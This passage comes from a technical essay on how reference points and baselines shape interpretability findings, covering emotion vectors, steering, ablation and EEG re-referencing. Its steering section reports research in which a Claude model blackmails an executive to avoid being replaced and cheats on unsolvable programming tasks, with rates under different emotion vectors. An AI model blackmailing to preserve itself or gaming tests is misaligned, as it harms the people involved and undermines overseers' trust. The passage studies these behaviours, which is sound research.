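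These axes depend on which emotions are in the list. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has no assistant training. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the axes correlated with those ratings at 0.72 for pleasantness and 0.67 for arousal. When he recomputed the axes from those 45 emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second axis, so he doesn't count arousal as replicated.

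The sign of the cosine between two emotion vectors depends on which mean is subtracted from them. Sofroniew and colleagues report negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness, and call this expected. With 171 emotions, subtracting their mean forces the average cosine between pairs to be only about −0.006, so a strongly negative value does reflect something about the stories. But if the vectors were measured from neutral text instead, joy and sadness might have a positive cosine, because both sets of stories are about people with strong feelings.

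*Gemotions*, a replication on Gemma 4 31B, also subtracts the mean over emotions. Its most negative pair was "disturbed" and "smug", at −0.80, followed by "disturbed" and "self-confident". Emotions like these can be far apart relative to an average without being opposites in ordinary language.

The length of each vector also changes with the average of the list, because it is the distance from that average. Hollowell found that longer vectors tend to belong to more pleasant emotions (a correlation of 0.41), and interprets length as scale or gain. The correlation may instead reflect only which emotions are on the list. The shortest vectors belong to general negative emotions such as "troubled", "upset" and "distressed", and a list with many negative emotions has an average close to these.

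The fact that the scores sum to zero also affects two findings about behaviour and training. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to compute a rating for each activity. An activity's "blissful" score correlated with its rating at 0.71, and its "hostile" score at −0.74. Because each activity's scores sum to zero across the emotions, if some scores rise with the rating, others must fall. Some negative correlations were therefore inevitable, but it is still informative that the correlation was positive for "blissful" and negative for "hostile", as expected.

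Sofroniew and colleagues found that training Claude as an assistant raised the scores for "brooding" and "gloomy" and lowered those for "playful" and "enthusiastic". Because some scores had to fall if others rose, this method can show a change in the mix of emotions, but not whether the model came to represent emotion more or less strongly overall.

### What steering adds

The best evidence that the vectors matter comes from adding them to the model's activations. In one test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible for the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. They added or subtracted vectors scaled to 5% of the typical activation length.

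| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% |

On seven programming tasks with no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector subtracted and about 70% of the time with it added, at twice the strength.

These are large effects, and they don't depend on where we put the zero of a score. They do depend on the directions, and therefore on the comparison set. Subtracting the calm vector, for example, is the same as adding

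m̄ − m(calm) = (170/171) × (the average of the other 170 emotions − m(calm))

Steering against the calm vector removes calm and also adds a mixture of every other emotion on the list, including panic, rage and terror. The steered model wrote in capitals about being murdered, which fits such a mixture better than an absence of calm alone.

Steering also shows that two vectors with a negative cosine don't necessarily have opposite effects. Adding the "happy" vector and adding the "sad" vector each lowered the blackmail rate. If the sad vector were the happy vector reversed, we would expect one to raise the rate when the other lowers it, at least for small changes. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that pleasantness alone doesn't drive the behaviour. It's also possible that many disturbances of this size lower the rate. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this.

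If the comparison set were neutral stories, every emotion vector would also contain what emotional stories have in common. Adding the "calm" vector would also add some general emotionality, and might not reduce blackmail as much. The replications don't test this, because they also subtract an average over emotions.

The same recipe can have different effects in other models. In the *Gemotions* blackmail test, the model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 82% with "calm" added and 91% with it subtracted. The project presents this as a demonstration of causal influence, but with 100 trials per condition, the nine-point difference between adding and subtracting "calm" could easily be chance.

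Hong found that emotion scores predicted preferences in Llama much as they do in Claude, but steering had the opposite effect. Adding emotions that correlated positively with preference made Llama like activities less. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's steering effect and its correlation with preference was −0.96, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong's explanation is that positive emotions made Llama reject unsafe activities more firmly.

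The reversed effects are tiny, though, ranging from about −5 to +1 points on a scale where the most and least preferred kinds of activity are 689 points apart. The effects in Claude ranged from about −300 to +200. The comparison set also differs. Hong's list has 171 emotions but includes "soothed" and "revolted", which aren't on Anthropic's list, so the average is different. A few different words probably don't explain a change of sign, but this isn't an exact replication.

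### Projecting out neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues checked the projection in step 4 by repeating their analyses without it. They report that it reduced fluctuations from token to token but that their qualitative findings also hold for the unprojected vectors. They don't give numbers for this, and the check doesn't cover the subtraction in step 3.

Hollowell's numbers for Gemma support them. The projection removed 18% of the variance among the emotion vectors and raised the correlations with human ratings from 0.68 to 0.72 for pleasantness and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal.

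In Qwen models, the projection changed far more. Khan, Ather and colleagues built vectors for eight emotions from short labelled comments in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). They subtracted the mean of the other seven emotions from each emotion's average, which gives the same direction as subtracting the mean of all eight but makes the vector 8/7 times as long. They then averaged the four positive vectors, subtracted the average of the four negative ones, and compared the result with a direction for positive versus negative tweets. The table gives their results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

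| Measure | Unprojected | Neutral variation projected out |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the sentiment direction | 0.076 | 0.717 |
| Effect of steering on the model's sentiment judgment | 0.112 | 0.393 |
| Accuracy of a probe using the eight emotion scores | 88.7% | 88.0% |

The unprojected vector did worse than the strongest of 50 random directions, which had a steering effect of 0.187. Looking only at the cosine and the steering, a researcher would conclude that this model's emotion vectors have little to do with sentiment. The probe shows that the sentiment information was present, and it can use that information by weighting the eight scores so that an irrelevant shared component cancels.

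The low cosine probably comes from a single direction that held 99.7% of the variance in neutral text. The mean over emotions can't be the cause, because it cancels when the negative vectors are subtracted from the positive ones. Qwen models have massive activations on early tokens, and Khan and colleagues averaged over whole comments. If the first token has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the average is about 800 for a comment of 10 tokens and about 400 for one of 20. Any difference in length between positive and negative comments would then affect the vector. Khan and colleagues didn't test this, but it would also explain why the projection matters less in the other studies, which start averaging at the 50th token and so leave out the first.

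### Agreement between sets of vectors

Researchers often compare emotion vectors from two models by computing the cosine between every pair of emotions within each model, then checking whether the two sets of cosines agree. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) did this for models of three sizes, each with and without further training, and found agreement between 0.992 and 0.996.

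Zero isn't a useful baseline for such a score. Hollowell also built vectors from Gemma's token embeddings, which no layer has processed yet. The table from these vectors agreed at 0.88 with the one from two thirds of the way through the network. Much of the pattern therefore comes from which words appear in which stories. Arousal was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 later, which suggests that the network computes arousal.

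Subtracting the mean makes these comparisons more meaningful. In the example with K concepts, the raw table contains 0.99 for every pair, so two such tables would agree almost perfectly whatever the concepts were. Hollowell also compared his tables using ordinary correlation, which subtracts the average entry, and no score changed by more than about 0.00004 because the average entry was already close to zero.

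Two sets of emotion vectors can have similar tables of pairwise cosines even when the vectors themselves differ. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues to build one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other person's. The two vectors for the same emotion are nearly perpendicular, but the cosines between emotions are very similar in both sets. A vector for "anger" therefore also depends on whose anger the examples show and which tokens are averaged.

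Other details of the method matter as well. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) separates the effects of the extraction method, its settings and numerical precision, and finds that they differ between models. It warns against interpreting a single correlation between two earlier studies without first separating these effects.

### Persona directions

Researchers use the same method for a model's personality, where the comparison set is often a list of characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a gamer, an oracle and a ghost. They also had the models answer as their usual selves. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the usual self minus the average over the roles the models fully adopted. Steering away from the Assistant end made models more willing to take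 on other identities and, at higher strengths, often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

Moving away from the Assistant on this axis means moving towards the average role on the list. Lu and colleagues compiled the list with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, and it includes bards, wraiths and leviathans. The theatrical style may come partly from these roles. A list of accountants, lawyers and nurses would have a different average role, and the axis might point in a different direction.

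Some evidence suggests that the axis isn't just a product of the subtraction. Lu and colleagues ran a PCA on the role vectors alone. The first component had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of each model, and the default Assistant was almost at one end. On the next nine components, it was well away from both ends. This shows that the contrast is also the main way these roles differ, but the PCA used the same list of roles as the subtraction.

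*Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction more cautiously, as a scale for measuring how far steering moves a model from Assistant to roleplay, without claiming that it is the one true persona direction. Adding any vector partly aligned with this scale will change the reading, so the paper estimates this passive contribution from random SAE features and subtracts it.

To build a vector for a single trait, researchers often compare a model's answers when told to show the trait with its answers when told to avoid it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) builds vectors for 53 traits this way. The two sets of answers are deliberately opposite, like the two concepts in the table, and the model's normal behaviour can be anywhere between them. Suppose a model scores 10 for politeness when told to be polite, 9 normally and 0 when told not to be polite. The politeness vector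 then mostly describes the difference between normal and rude answers. Subtracting the average of normal answers instead would give a much shorter vector, possibly in another direction.

*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses both kinds of comparison to look for deception and sycophancy. It finds one set of directions by subtracting the mean over all personas and running PCA, and another by subtracting the average of the honest personas from the average of the deceptive ones. The mean over all personas cancels in the second contrast, so adding an honest persona to the list would change the result, but adding an unrelated one wouldn't.

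## Is the shared component noise, or does the model use it?

Subtracting a shared component from stored activations doesn't affect the model that produced them, but it can hide something the model uses. To test whether the model uses the component, researchers change it while the model is running and measure how much worse the predictions become.

### Zero or the mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, overwrote the massive activations in two Llama 2 models at the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the model run normally. They replaced each of these values (at most four in a short text for the smaller model) with either zero or its average over 100 other texts.

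| Model | New value | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| | zero | too large to compute | 36.75% |
| | mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| | zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| | mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Three of the tasks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Setting a handful of massive activations to zero therefore reduced both models to guessing, while setting them to their mean did no measurable harm. The models need these activations, but only as constants, because their exact values on a particular text make almost no difference.

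In Llama 2 7B, the largest value averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second averages −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. These standard deviations are hundreds of times larger than a typical coordinate, which is about 0.2, yet removing the variation has no effect. RMSNorm probably explains why. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, as we would expect if the two values grow and shrink together. If they do, the activation changes in length but hardly in direction, and RMSNorm removes differences in length.

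The zero condition is also more drastic than it looks, because it changes the token's other coordinates. RMSNorm normally shrinks them when massive activations are present, so setting those activations to zero restores the others to full size. The next layer then receives the token's ordinary content instead of the nearly constant vector that its attention heads learned to detect.

As a control, Mingjie Sun and colleagues set the same number of median-sized activations to zero and saw no loss in performance. This shows that the model works without most sets of four activations. But changing 0.2 to zero is a tiny change, so the control doesn't show what would happen if other activations were changed by as much as those in the main experiment.

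*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the experiment on many more models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

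Replacing massive activations with their mean was harmless almost everywhere, so they are close to constant in most models. Models vary a great deal in how much they depend on these activations. The paper found no reliable way to predict this, only a weak tendency for models to depend on them most when the values rise abruptly in the first layers, stay flat, and fall abruptly at the end.

The mean in these experiments is the average of only the massive values, and the later paper computes it separately for first tokens and other tokens. It differs from the mean vector over all tokens, which contains only a small fraction of a value that is massive on one token. Replacing the first token's activation with that vector would be much like setting the massive value to zero.

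### What attention sinks do

A sink can let a head do almost nothing, as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does when there is no apostrophe. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, for some tasks, softmax attention must form a sink in at least some heads. In these tasks, the model must leave its output unchanged on most inputs and compute something only when a trigger appears. Models that used ReLU in place of softmax learned such a task without sinks, because their attention weights can all be zero.

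A head that attends mostly to the sink isn't always inactive, because it can still matter on the few tokens where it attends to something else. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) set the outputs of suspected inactive heads to zero while the models answered exam questions, and concluded that more than 12% of heads were inactive on average. The length of a head's output vector predicted inactivity better than its attention weights did.

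Barbero and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks also limit mixing. Attention replaces vectors with weighted averages, and repeated averaging makes tokens more alike. They prove a limit on how much a change to one token can affect another by the last layer. This limit depends on the attention weights multiplied along every path between the two tokens. If each token on a path through three layers gives 20% of its attention to the one before, the product is 0.2³, or 0.008. If a sink takes 80% of all the attention, each 20% becomes 4%, and the product falls to 0.000064.

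To test this in Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced how far the effect spread. It spread much further without the BOS token. But Gemma 7B predicts text badly without that token, so the wider spread may partly result from the model malfunctioning. In their own training runs, removing the token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 for a small model that always had it at the start during training. The loss barely rose for a model that never had one at a fixed position.

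Their experiments with text length avoid this problem because they compare intact models. Models with 120 million parameters formed almost no sinks when trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but many when trained on sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Larger models also have more sinks. The share of heads that give the BOS token more than 80% of their attention is 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Both trends fit the idea that longer texts and deeper networks need more protection from mixing.

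By contrast, Shangwen Sun and colleagues, whose training experiments the section on shared components described, found that sinks mostly disappear when the training loss leaves out early positions. When the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 6,144, 5.8% of heads had a sink. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when predicting from nearby ones. These models should have had many sinks if long texts alone created the need for them. However, the researchers measured sinks only at the start of a text, where these models had not been trained to predict, so the two results may describe different parts of a text.

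### Training a model without them

The same experiments show that a model doesn't need either phenomenon. Changing the normalisation removed most of the massive activations, and attention gates removed most of the sinks. Neither change made predictions worse.

This doesn't conflict with the collapse of Llama 2, whose other weights had adapted to the massive activations. For anyone interpreting an existing model, the relevant test is to remove the component from that model. The training experiments show that the shared component isn't essential to language modelling, so we shouldn't expect to find it in every future model.

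The function may also move elsewhere. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in models that process images. No-op sinks are the kind described so far, with very short value vectors. Broadcast sinks have value vectors of normal length, so heads that attend to them add roughly the same vector to every part of the image. When Fesser and colleagues trained a model with attention gates, no-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

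They also replaced the sinks' value vectors in existing models. For broadcast sinks, replacing the value vector with zero changed the final activations substantially, but using the head's average sink value, or the sink value from a different image, changed them much less. As with massive activations, the model uses the sinks' contribution, but that contribution is nearly the same for every input.

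Later layers depend on the broadcast, but an analysis of centred data can easily miss it because subtracting each image's mean removes it completely.

### When the average difference is the finding

A shared component can also contain what a researcher is looking for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow topic. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, some had trained on bad medical or financial advice, and some played a game in which they had to hide a word.

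For each one, the researchers ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the topic. They recorded the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each position. To interpret the average difference, they inserted it into a prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted, and separately added it to the activations while the model wrote text.

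Both methods revealed the topic. For one model, trained only on number sequences that gave it a hidden preference for cats, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". To measure how useful these results are, the researchers asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent found the broad topic in 91% of cases. Without the results, it succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

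Centring each model's activations separately would erase any shift that fine-tuning adds equally to every text. If the original model's activations on two texts are (4, 1) and (6, 3), and fine-tuning adds (0, 2) to both, then the centred activations are (-1, -1) and (1, 1) in both models.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (4, 1) | (6, 3) | (5, 2) |
| Fine-tuned model | (4, 3) | (6, 5) | (5, 4) |
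| Original, minus its own mean | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Fine-tuned, minus its own mean | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

After centring, the two models look identical. CKA includes this centring, so it would give them a perfect score of 1. Subtracting the same vector from both, such as the original model's mean, would preserve the difference.

The average difference also affects behaviour. In three models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of each activation along this direction with the original model's value for the same token. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two. The same replacement along directions from random pairs of activations had almost no effect in most cases. The researchers suspect overfitting, because every training document shares the topic, so the model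 can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time.

Mixing in as much ordinary text as topic text stopped the agent from identifying the topic reliably, and broad training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant, left few or no readable traces. A mean difference won't expose everything a model has learned, but a researcher who discards it by default would miss the cases where it does reveal the topic.

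### The global signal in brain imaging

Brain imaging has a long-running dispute about the same choice. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in many brain regions over time, and researchers use correlations between regions to identify networks. The average over all regions at each moment is the global signal. Breathing and head movement affect it, so many researchers remove it. For each region's signal xᵢ, they find the multiple of the global signal g that fits best and subtract it:

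yᵢ = xᵢ − βᵢg, where βᵢ = cov(xᵢ, g) / var(g)

This is global signal regression. Since g is the average of the xᵢ, the average of the βᵢ is cov(g, g)/var(g), which is 1. The corrected signals therefore sum to zero at every moment, as EEG channels do with the average reference. If one region's signal rises, the sum of the others must fall, so some correlations must be negative.

Regressing out the global signal can create extreme negative correlations. Suppose half the brain regions follow a signal a and the other half follow an unrelated signal b of equal variance. The global signal is (a + b)/2, and each region's regression coefficient β on it is 1. After the regression, the first half follows (a − b)/2 and the second half follows (b − a)/2, so two unrelated networks have a correlation of −1. The same happens to the concept vectors for "happy" and "Tuesday" after subtracting their mean.

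Critics have used this argument against reports that networks active at rest and networks active during tasks work in opposition. They also point out that part of the global signal comes from neural activity, such as changes in wakefulness, so removing it discards some of what researchers want to measure. Defenders reply that leaving it in makes regions look connected only because the person moved or breathed. They add that the arithmetic guarantees some negative correlations but doesn't determine which regions will have them.

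Neither side can settle the matter by deleting the global signal from a living brain and seeing what the person can no longer do. Researchers can run that experiment on a neural network, but the result depends on what they replace the deleted activity with.

### Ablation needs a baseline

Ablation experiments measure the importance of an attention head or other component by replacing its output and measuring how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

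*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its mean μ and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the second. The paper uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is completely switched off.

Suppose three heads each output one number, later layers use the sum, and we measure damage as the average squared change in that sum. Heads B and C each have two possible outputs, which occur equally often.

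| Head | Output | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 or −2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 4 or 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

With zero ablation, head A is by far the most important and B the least, but with mean ablation or resampling, B is the most important and A doesn't matter at all. If a head's output has mean μ and variance σ², the damage is μ² + σ² for zero ablation, σ² for mean ablation and 2σ² for resampling. Resampling does twice the damage of mean ablation because it removes the correct variation and also adds incorrect variation from another input.

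Mean and resample ablation always agree on the ranking in this example because the output is a simple sum, which isn't true of real networks. Head B's mean is 0, a value it never outputs, so later layers in a real network may respond to it unpredictably. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from giving later layers a misleading value, one that either belongs to a different input or conflicts with the rest of the model's computation.

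To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. This constant is the mean in the three-head example, but usually not in GPT-2. They tested GPT-2's heads and MLPs on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply the other name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Since a constant carries no information about the input, any damage beyond the optimal amount must come from spoofing. By this measure, most of the usual ablation score for a typical component doesn't measure lost information.

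### Does the choice change which parts look important?

Li and Janson also compared how the ablation methods rank components. Their standard was the ranking they got by replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information but keeps nearly everything else. The rank correlation with this standard was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

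*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used the same kind of sentence to look for GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. It ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone and scored how well the ranking picked out known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean. Its own method, which removes heads in combination, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement tested, so a better experimental design can matter more than the choice of baseline.

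The baseline also affects tests of circuits, the small sets of components that supposedly carry out a task. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything else and checking whether the model still performs the task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that circuits scored lower with resampling than with the mean, and that they scored higher when the mean was taken over more sentences. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation but reports that, in early tests, a stricter criterion based on activations from other inputs was much harder for circuits to meet.

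Other evidence suggests that the choice of reference point often matters little. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed the circuits for six tasks from five language models, using both zero and mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons. Their main conclusion, that removing the heads and MLPs in one task's circuit harms other tasks about as much as that task, also held under both methods.

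These results are compatible with the ones from GPT-2. Li and Subramani chose each circuit beforehand by a separate method, then removed the same components using zero ablation and mean ablation. Their results show that the two ablations do similar total damage when applied to a given set of components, but they don't show that the two would rank individual components alike.

### The size and place of a change

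Even with a sensible replacement, the damage from ablation may not come from losing what the component computed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this on image classifiers. Mean ablation adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the block's mean output minus its actual output. As a control, they added the same vector with its coordinates shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to the block's output.

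In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled control lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of at most a few hundredths of a point. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled control, so the test can detect lost content where it matters.

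MambaVision's blocks do contribute something useful. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single removals added together, and far more than shuffled changes of the same size. The blocks seem to compensate for one another, so removing them one at a time misses what they contribute together.

A similar control would strengthen the experiment on massive activations. Researchers could change other coordinates of the first token by a vector of the same length and see whether Llama 2 still collapses. The success of mean replacement already shows that the model can use a constant in the coordinates that Mingjie Sun and colleagues set to zero, but this control would show how much of the collapse is specific to those coordinates.

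### Baselines for attribution

Methods that use gradients instead of ablation also need a reference point. Integrated gradients, a widely used method from 2017, explains a model's output F(x) by comparing the input x with a baseline x′. The score of input coordinate i is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average gradient of F with respect to that coordinate along the straight line from x′ to x, and the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). If the baseline is a black image, every black pixel scores zero, even in a picture of a black cat. Li and Subramani use a version of this method to choose their circuits, with a slightly altered prompt as the baseline, so a component that has the same activation on both prompts scores zero however much the output depends on it. Tests of attribution methods also depend on a reference point. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked more than 15 methods by replacing the pixels that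 each one marked as important and measuring the effect on an image classifier. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether the replacements were zeros, averages, noise or blurred versions of the image.

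## How should a finding that depends on the reference be reported?

EEG researchers never settled on one reference. Yao, Qin and colleagues count more than ten in current use, and warn that the variety makes results from different laboratories hard to reproduce and compare. Professional bodies have mostly responded by asking authors to name their reference and give readers enough information to judge how a different one might have changed the result.

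### What EEG guidelines ask for

*Guidelines for using human event-related potentials to study cognition* (Picton, Bentin and colleagues, 2000), written by a committee of the Society for Psychophysiological Research, is one of the most explicit sets of rules. It uses "must" for rules that apply in every case and "should" for rules that an author may break with a good reason. Naming the reference is a "must", but plotting the results under a second reference is only "often helpful", mainly for comparison with papers that used a different one. The paper's example is the P300, which at a forehead electrode is usually negative with the average reference and positive with an ear or mastoid reference, so a reader who doesn't know the references can't tell whether two papers on the P300 agree.

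A report may need to say how its reference was computed, because the name alone can be ambiguous. Picton and colleagues describe two ways to compute an average reference, one that includes the original reference electrode and one that leaves it out. In the three-electrode example from the section on EEG, the recording referenced to the mastoid was (4, 2, 0). Its average is 2 with the mastoid included and 3 without it, so the frontal effect is 2 µV if the average includes the mastoid and 1 µV if it doesn't.

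*Issues and recommendations from the OHBM COBIDAS MEEG committee* (Pernet, Garrido and colleagues, 2020) presents newer recommendations from the Organization for Human Brain Mapping. Authors must always report the location of the reference electrode. Those who re-reference must also state which channel or weighted sum they subtracted, and those who use a Laplacian must give the software and settings. The committee also recommends including the recording site in the name of a response ("vertex N100" instead of "N100"), because the response's sign can change with the reference. It doesn't prescribe one way to analyze the data, and writes that there are "only optimal solutions to a given problem".

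Babiloni, Barry and colleagues (2020), in *International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN)*, recommend that laboratories doing clinical research on the resting brain record from more than one possible reference electrode, including at least one off the scalp, so that researchers can compare references later. The comparison matters for waveforms and frequency spectra, they explain, but not for the contour lines of a voltage map at a single instant.

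In *The GREENBEAN Checklist for Reporting Studies Evaluating the Effectiveness of EEG-Based Biomarkers*, Ewen, Babiloni and colleagues (2024) also want reports on a medical test to be complete enough for a clinic to apply it. Anyone who deploys a detector like the one for sleeper agents needs equally complete reports, because the detector's alarm threshold depends on the reference point.

### How far practice follows

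Compliance is patchy. Pernet and colleagues complain that many published papers omit basic details of the recording, most often the filter settings. Variation among analyses is easier to measure. In the EEGManyPipelines project, 168 teams tested the same eight hypotheses on the same recordings of 33 people doing a memory task. No two teams processed and analyzed the data in the same way, according to the project's final report, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *EEGManyPipelines*.

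The teams' average agreement on the hypotheses about event-related potentials was 76.9%, which the report calls a high consensus. But if this figure is the share of teams on the majority side, it can't fall below 50%, so 76.9% is only about halfway between an even split and unanimity.

ANT Neuro's *Assessing the impact of analytical choices on EEG results*, a conference abstract from the project, reports that the reference and one filter setting were the main processing choices that predicted how large a difference between conditions a team found. Whether the difference was significant depended more on the baseline period and the correction for multiple tests. This makes sense, because a new reference can change an effect's size without moving it across a significance threshold.

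The teams chose their own references, so these are only correlations. A team that prefers the mastoids may also prefer certain electrodes or filters. *Garden of forking paths in ERP research* deliberately varied the analysis by running 14 pipelines on one dataset about the N400, a response to unexpected words. The reference was again one of the choices that changed at least some outcomes.

### Measures that don't depend on the reference

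Researchers can also report a number that is the same under every reference. In EEG this is often global field power, the standard deviation of the voltages v₁ to vₙ across all n electrodes at one instant:

GFP = √[((v₁ − v̄)² + … + (vₙ − v̄)²) / n]

Here v̄ is the mean voltage. A new reference adds the same number to every voltage and to the mean, so it cancels. In the three-electrode example, the effect was (2, 0, −2) relative to infinity and (4, 2, 0) relative to the mastoid. Both give √(8/3), or 1.63 µV.

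Global field power also lets researchers avoid choosing an electrode. *Spontaneous Necker-cube reversals may not be that spontaneous* looked for brain activity that precedes a switch in how a person sees an ambiguous cube. The researchers didn't know where or when to expect this activity, so they first used global field power to find the relevant moments.

Global field power doesn't depend on location or sign, so it is the same for (2, 0, −2) and (−2, 0, 2). To compare the shapes of two maps, researchers subtract each map's mean, divide by its global field power and measure how much the results differ. They then shuffle the condition labels many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. *Somatosensory cross-modal activation and changes in cortical somatosensory evoked potential responses*, a study of people deaf in one ear, used this kind of test and counted only differences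 that lasted at least 20 milliseconds.

*Aging Modulates Prefrontal Plasticity Induced by Executive Control Training* explains why it helps to separate the strength of an EEG map from its shape. A change in strength alone suggests that the same brain sources are more or less active, while a change in shape means that the configuration of sources has changed. However, an unchanged shape does not prove that the sources are the same, because different sources can produce the same map (*Spatiotemporal Analysis of Multichannel EEG*).

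Global field power still depends on where the electrodes are. If the cap in the example had no frontal electrode, the remaining values would be (0, −2) and the result would be 1 µV instead of 1.63.

*A Comparative Study of Different EEG Reference Choices for Event-Related Potentials* split recordings into components under four references and found that the size and timing of the components' peaks did not differ significantly between references. The mean of each component's scalp map did differ. It was highest with linked mastoids, about zero with the average reference and negative with the vertex. Changing the reference shifts the mean over all channels, and the average reference sets it to zero by definition, so this difference is not evidence about the brain.

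For network activations, the usual change of reference subtracts the same vector c from every input. The counterpart of global field power is therefore the spread across inputs:

√(average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. For the activations (5, 3, 1) and (7, 3, 5), this is √5, or 2.24, whatever c is. A few massive activations can dominate it, so it still matters which tokens a researcher includes.

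### A procedure for activations

The EEG advice translates into four steps for interpretability. The example here is the most common kind of finding, the score x·d − c·d of an activation x along a direction d of length 1, measured from a reference point c.

1. State which vector c is, the data and tokens that define it, the tokens left out and any directions projected out.
2. Repeat the result with the zero vector, the mean over a broad sample of text and the mean over a matched comparison set.
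3. Report a quantity that doesn't depend on c, such as the difference between two conditions.
4. Name the comparison in the claim itself.

The first step takes only a few lines. A paper could say, for example, that c is the mean activation after layer 20 over all tokens in 50,000 web pages, excluding the first token on each page and any token whose activation is more than ten times the median length, and that no directions were projected out.

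Readers can convert scores from one reference point to another if the paper gives the raw scores x·d and one extra number, c·d, for each reference point c. Projecting out a direction u (of length 1) is harder to reverse, because it subtracts (x·u)(u·d) from the score, and this amount varies from text to text. Papers that do this should also report the scores without the projection. Sofroniew and colleagues checked their emotion vectors without the projection, but did not make a similar check for the mean they subtracted.

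The matched set takes the most work to build. Its texts should match the texts under study in topic, length and format but lack the concept, and the averages should cover the same token positions. Otherwise the score may measure a difference in length or topic.

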